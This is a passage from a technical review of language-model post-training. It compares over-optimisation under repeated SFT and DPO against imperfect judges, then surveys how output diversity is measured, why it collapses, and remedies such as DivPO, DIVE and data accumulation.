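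A falling chosen reward isn't always a bad sign. In the Reddit experiments, summaries improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after a certain point. A tool call, like a mathematical answer, has few good alternatives, which may explain the difference from summarisation. Tang's evidence is also limited to one model, and the training pairs came from the same set of tasks as the evaluation. The banking score was only 0.058 before DPO, so its collapse was a small absolute change.

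A separate judge that doesn't label the pairs is a more direct check. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 this way. But repeatedly choosing checkpoints with the same judge can eventually favour ones that exploit its errors too.

### Whether repeated SFT over-optimises too

In theory, repeated SFT can over-optimise just as DPO can, because ideal rounds of SFT and of DPO with a refreshed reference produce the same family of distributions. With the same flawed judge and an equal KL divergence from the original model, both would be equally over-optimised. Any advantage for SFT at equal KL would have to come from differences between real and ideal training. One possible source is DPO's tendency to move probability to responses outside the data.

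SFT does have a limit on how far each ideal round can go. Training on the best of N samples raises the KL divergence from the previous model by at most

$$\log N - 1 + \frac{1}{N}$$

which is 0.64 nats for four samples. Five ideal rounds with four samples each are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 samples from the original model, with a total divergence of at most 5.9 nats. An exact DPO round with a small beta has no such fixed limit. Real SFT can exceed these figures, because fitting a finite training set also changes the model in ways that have nothing to do with the judge.

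A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection, which involved no further training of the policy. Both methods over-optimised, but the formula relating true reward to KL divergence was different for each. The same KL divergence can therefore come with more over-optimisation under one method than under another. These measurements are the closest to filtered SFT, although they involve neither SFT nor repeated rounds.

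There is little direct evidence on repeated SFT. In Singh and colleagues' programming experiments, test accuracy fell in the second round, which resembles over-optimisation but could be ordinary overfitting to a small set of problems. Yuan and colleagues found that adding only the model's highly graded answers as SFT examples did not help, whereas DPO on preference pairs did. A method that brings no gain may also be slow to over-optimise, but that is little reason to prefer it.

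None of these studies trains one model with repeated SFT and another with repeated DPO against the same flawed judge, then compares their true quality at equal KL divergence. They therefore don't test whether SFT over-optimises more slowly than DPO for the same change in the model. An experiment could test this with the gold-model method by using the same proxy judge for both runs and measuring the gold score and KL divergence after every round.

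## Loss of output diversity

Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised policies probably failed to recover because their outputs had lost variety. This loss can also stall self-training even with a perfect judge, because neither SFT nor DPO can learn from samples that all contain the same mistake. It also makes a model less useful to people who want several ideas, stories or points of view.

### How researchers measure diversity

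*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes diversity within a prompt from diversity across prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question can still give different answers to different questions, but sampling it twice on the same prompt is pointless. Self-training depends mainly on diversity within a prompt.

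| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Counts the different sequences of one to five words in a set of responses, adjusted for length | Differently worded responses with the same content look diverse |
| Embedding distance | Turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then takes one minus the average similarity | Different solutions to one problem may look alike |
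| Logical diversity | A classifier checks whether sentences from different responses contradict or imply each other | Contradictions may be mistakes, not different views |
| Distinct methods | Counts different chains of equations, or compares the structure of programs | Works only for tasks with formal steps |
| Token entropy | Measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the next token | A choice between synonyms can count as much as a choice between methods |
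| Pass@N at large N | Counts the problems solved at least once in N attempts | Ignores variety among correct answers |

The Vendi score converts embedding similarities into an effective number of different responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen completely dissimilar ones score 16. If the sixteen form two completely dissimilar groups of identical responses, an even split scores 2 and a fifteen-to-one split scores 1.26.

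These measures often disagree. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by a pretrained model with stories by a version trained to reason before answering. The trained version told more similar stories in more varied words. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a case of the reverse, in which SFT on human feedback about essays widened the range of comments a model made but narrowed the vocabulary within each type of comment.

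Entropy and pass@N can also diverge. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three lengths of SFT on a 500-problem MATH test. The last column shows pass@K, where K is the number of attempts, calculated as pass@1 plus the reported gap between the two.

| SFT | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Long | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

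Entropy fell throughout, but pass@K rose at first and then fell. Moderate SFT probably removed mostly wrong answers, whereas long SFT also removed correct answers that the model had given only occasionally.

### Why some loss is useful

A model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making mistakes. In the earlier example of an ideal round with a perfect filter, entropy over the two correct answers and the wrong ones fell from 0.90 to 0.56 nats, although the ratio between the two correct answers did not change.

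Karouzos and colleagues separate the diversity lost by eliminating wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones by measuring embedding distance on all responses and again on only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in distance remained among correct responses. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP's programming tasks and under 10% on HumanEval's.

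The narrowing limits the gain from majority voting, which some self-training loops use to judge answers. With 16 samples per problem, voting raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24%, but the reasoning model's by only 0.4%. The reasoning model already solved 93% of the problems in one attempt, so it also had less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

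### Four causes

| Cause | Under SFT | Under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for reward | Yes | Yes, and potentially much faster when beta is small |
| Few samples per prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Judges who prefer typical answers | If they select the targets | If they label the pairs |
| The push against rejected answers | No | Yes |

Selecting for reward makes a model's outputs less diverse even with unlimited samples, because small differences in reward grow into large differences in probability over repeated rounds, as theory predicts. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty used in preference training, which leads models to overweight majority opinions.

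Small samples reduce diversity even when the judge has no preference. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time is missing from eight samples 66% of the time. SFT then lowers its probability as the selected answers gain, and DPO has no term that protects it. If a model fits n samples per prompt exactly, the chance that two of its answers differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. After ten rounds, that chance averages 35% of its original value with ten samples per prompt and 90% with 100. Real models share weights between prompts, so examples from one prompt can help preserve a method missing from another prompt's samples.

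People also tend to prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of lost diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators favour responses to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones, and more preference data does not remove the effect.

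A simple calculation shows how DPO can magnify this bias. Suppose that typicality adds α log π_ref(y | x) to the reward. Between equally good answers, the best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, an answer that was nine times as likely as another becomes 27 times as likely. An answer key has no bias towards typical answers, but a majority vote favours them by design.

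Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking DPO* that these responses have the dominant influence on the loss. Pushing them down can also take probability from other good responses, through the squeezing effect described earlier.

### Which training stage loses most

In an early comparison of training stages, Kirk and colleagues measured output diversity after SFT and after reinforcement learning, using PPO rather than DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but their logical diversity hardly differed. Diversity across summaries of different posts fell less.

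Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty lowered both performance and the diversity of outputs for the same prompt, although it should have kept the policy closer to the more diverse SFT model. They didn't measure how much diversity SFT itself had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates token-level diversity from the diversity of whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

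Three studies from 2026 start from the pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tested the older OLMo 2 model at the same stages. A separate language model read ten responses to a prompt in sequence. The score depended on how hard the last response was to predict from the other nine, and was multiplied by a measure of plausibility so that random text would not count as diverse.

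In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied Zephyr, a chat model built by training Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped those with similar wording.

| Model and measure | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, embedding distance | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, embedding distance | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
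| OLMo 2, general instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| OLMo 2, prompts from a diversity benchmark | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |
| Zephyr, groups of answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | not applicable |
| Zephyr, token entropy in nats | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 | not applicable |

SFT accounts for the largest drop in diversity in the first four rows. In OLMo 2, it caused 76% of the total drop on general instructions and 63% on the diversity benchmark. Some of the lost variety was probably of little use, since a pretrained model often continues a prompt instead of answering it.

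Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, a step not shown in the table. Diversity fell from 100% to 38% during the Think SFT stage, rose to 62% during the Instruct SFT stage, and then fell to 39% during DPO, a relative drop of 37%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think model's SFT data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two versions also had different starting points and DPO data. Both ended at about the same level of diversity, so broader data may delay the loss more than prevent it. Making the Think models answer without first reasoning did not restore diversity.

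Whether SFT or DPO reduced diversity more in Zephyr depends on the measure. The two stages removed almost the same number of answer groups, but DPO lowered entropy more than twice as much. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu uses this evidence to blame DPO for the loss, although the number of groups gives little reason to single it out. After DPO and reinforcement learning, a Tulu 3 model's answers fell into a single group for only 0.5% of questions, so the loss also depends on the training recipe.

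Reinforcement learning had small and mixed effects on diversity on average, but its effect on individual tasks could be large. On GSM8K, it reduced Olmo 3 Instruct's diversity by 37% of the pretrained model's level. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model kept 93% of its diversity across all tasks. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, so they had also improved much less.

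*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts only differences that matter for the task and finds that further training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reduce this functional diversity. The model had already been post-trained, so it may have lost much of its variety before this further training.

These results apply only indirectly to self-training, because the SFT targets came largely from other models. A narrow set of teacher models can make SFT look worse than it would if it used the model's own varied samples. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds of training, diversity fell under SFT, DPO and alternation between the two, though variety in meaning fell slightly less under DPO.

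### Choosing rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues changed how DPO selects its pairs. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), works as follows.

1. Sample several responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses close to the highest score in a "good" group and those close to the lowest score in a "poor" group. A setting ρ (rho) controls how much of the score range each group covers.
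3. Choose the rarest response in the good group and reject the most common one in the poor group.
4. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

DivPO can measure a response's rarity by its low probability under the model, its use of infrequent words, or another language model's judgement. If ρ is zero, DivPO reduces to ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. Unlike ordinary DPO, DivPO evens out how often the model gives equally good answers.

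*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by prompting it for a random person's name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The table shows the number of different values for each attribute as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. In the DivPO rows, word frequency is the measure of rarity.

| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
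|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT, fixed samples | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO, fixed samples | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed samples | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| SFT, fresh samples at every step | 17.1% | 99.5% |
| DPO, fresh samples at every step | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, fresh samples at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Drawing fresh samples more than halved the diversity of DPO's outputs but made little difference to SFT's. The comparison with the untrained model is less reliable, because repeats become more common as the number of valid outputs grows. Out of 10,000 attempts, the untrained model produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, and the model trained with SFT on fixed samples produced about 1,740.

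With fresh samples, DivPO's outputs were more than six times as diverse as DPO's and scored slightly higher on the reward model. In a creative writing task where the models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO with a ρ of 30% was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower.

In another test, the original Llama model turned each trained model's keywords into 16 one-paragraph stories per title. A larger ρ brought more variety and lower quality:

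| Source of keywords | Different words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| SFT | 704.4 | 0.1633 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO with one fixed batch of training data and with continual resampling, but not over separate rounds of self-training. Rare answers with mistakenly high scores could be a problem over many rounds, because DivPO would favour them repeatedly.

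Another approach, Soft Preference Learning, proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changes the KL penalty instead of the preference pairs. It splits the penalty into entropy and cross-entropy terms, so that a developer can encourage variety separately from closeness to the reference model. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) retested the method and found that it produced more diverse responses than standard preference training in most cases. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, Soft Preference Learning produced the least diverse responses of all the methods compared, and on two models its responses were lower in quality than the starting model's.

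### Selecting for variety over several rounds

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested a remedy for diversity loss over six rounds of self-training in mathematics. They began with SFT of Mistral-7B on human solutions, then trained with DPO plus an NLL term.

1. Sample 10 or 50 solutions per problem and add them to the solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. Sort the solutions into correct and incorrect with an answer key.
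3. Remove extreme outliers, using sentence embeddings to find them.
4. Pick one solution at random, then keep adding whichever solution most increases the diversity of the selected set.
5. Build up to five preference pairs per problem and train on them.

Without these changes, diversity fell steadily, and it fell further with 50 samples per problem than with 10. A larger sample is more likely to include both correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, so it can also supply more pairs and more training. Small samples could therefore still cause some of the loss, although this result seems to contradict that idea. Diversity fell most on the easiest problems.

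The table shows each method's best round with 50 samples per problem. Both diversity measures cover correct solutions only.

| Test and method | Distinct word sequences | Embedding distance | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary rounds | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, earlier samples added | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| GSM8K, selection for variety | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
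| GSM8K, both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, ordinary rounds | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, earlier samples added | 0.635 | 0.247 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| MATH, selection for variety | 0.694 | 0.264 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| MATH, both | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Selecting solutions for variety accounted for most of the increase in diversity. The full method slightly raised pass@1 but lowered pass@50 on MATH by two points, or about 100 of the 5,000 test problems. With 10 samples per problem, it instead raised pass@50 on MATH by three points. Greater variety among correct solutions did not reliably help the model solve more problems. Qin and colleagues used word sequences and embeddings both to select solutions and to measure diversity, but measures not used for selection, including the number of distinct equation chains, also improved.

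Keeping earlier samples preserved diversity better than drawing more new ones. By the sixth round, a run that had drawn 60 samples per problem and kept its old ones was more diverse than a run that had drawn 210 and selected only from the newest. Extra sampling may not recover a type of solution that the model has stopped producing.

### Mixing in earlier or human data

Keeping old data also comes up in research on model collapse, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models. Rare kinds of text disappear first, because they are the most likely to be missing from a finite sample. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified language model that collapse is unavoidable when training uses only synthetic data. It also estimates how much synthetic data can be mixed with real data without causing collapse.

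Much depends on whether new data replace the old or are added to them. When data accumulate, a developer trains a model on real text, adds text generated by that model to everything collected so far, and trains the next model on the whole collection. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two approaches using small language models pretrained on children's stories. Loss on real text rose over repeated rounds when synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when the data accumulated. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises later theory as showing that variance shrinks to zero under replacement but remains stable under accumulation.

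The share of real data does not have to stay constant. If every round adds as much synthetic text as there was real text at the start, real text makes up 10% of the collection after nine rounds. *Position* (2025), which reviews competing definitions of model collapse, points out that this share can approach zero while the error stays bounded. The earlier calculation for small samples gives a similar result. With ten answers per round, replacing the old answers each time leaves 35% of the variety after ten rounds. Starting with ten original answers and adding ten new ones each round leaves about 94%, however many rounds follow.

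These studies mostly concern training on a model's own outputs without a judge to select among them, so they address diversity lost through sampling more directly than diversity lost through selection. When a judge is used, the reference data in SFT keep bad answers, as well as good ones, from becoming too rare. Old samples can also limit quality, as in *I-SHEEP*.

Qin and colleagues tested accumulation in self-training more directly in runs that added earlier samples without selecting for variety. On MATH with 10 samples per problem, adding the earlier samples slightly lowered every diversity measure in the main comparison, but raised pass@1 from 17.6% to 19.4% and pass@50 from 58% to 61%. The added samples all came from earlier versions of the model, so the experiment did not test whether mixing in human solutions would preserve more variety.
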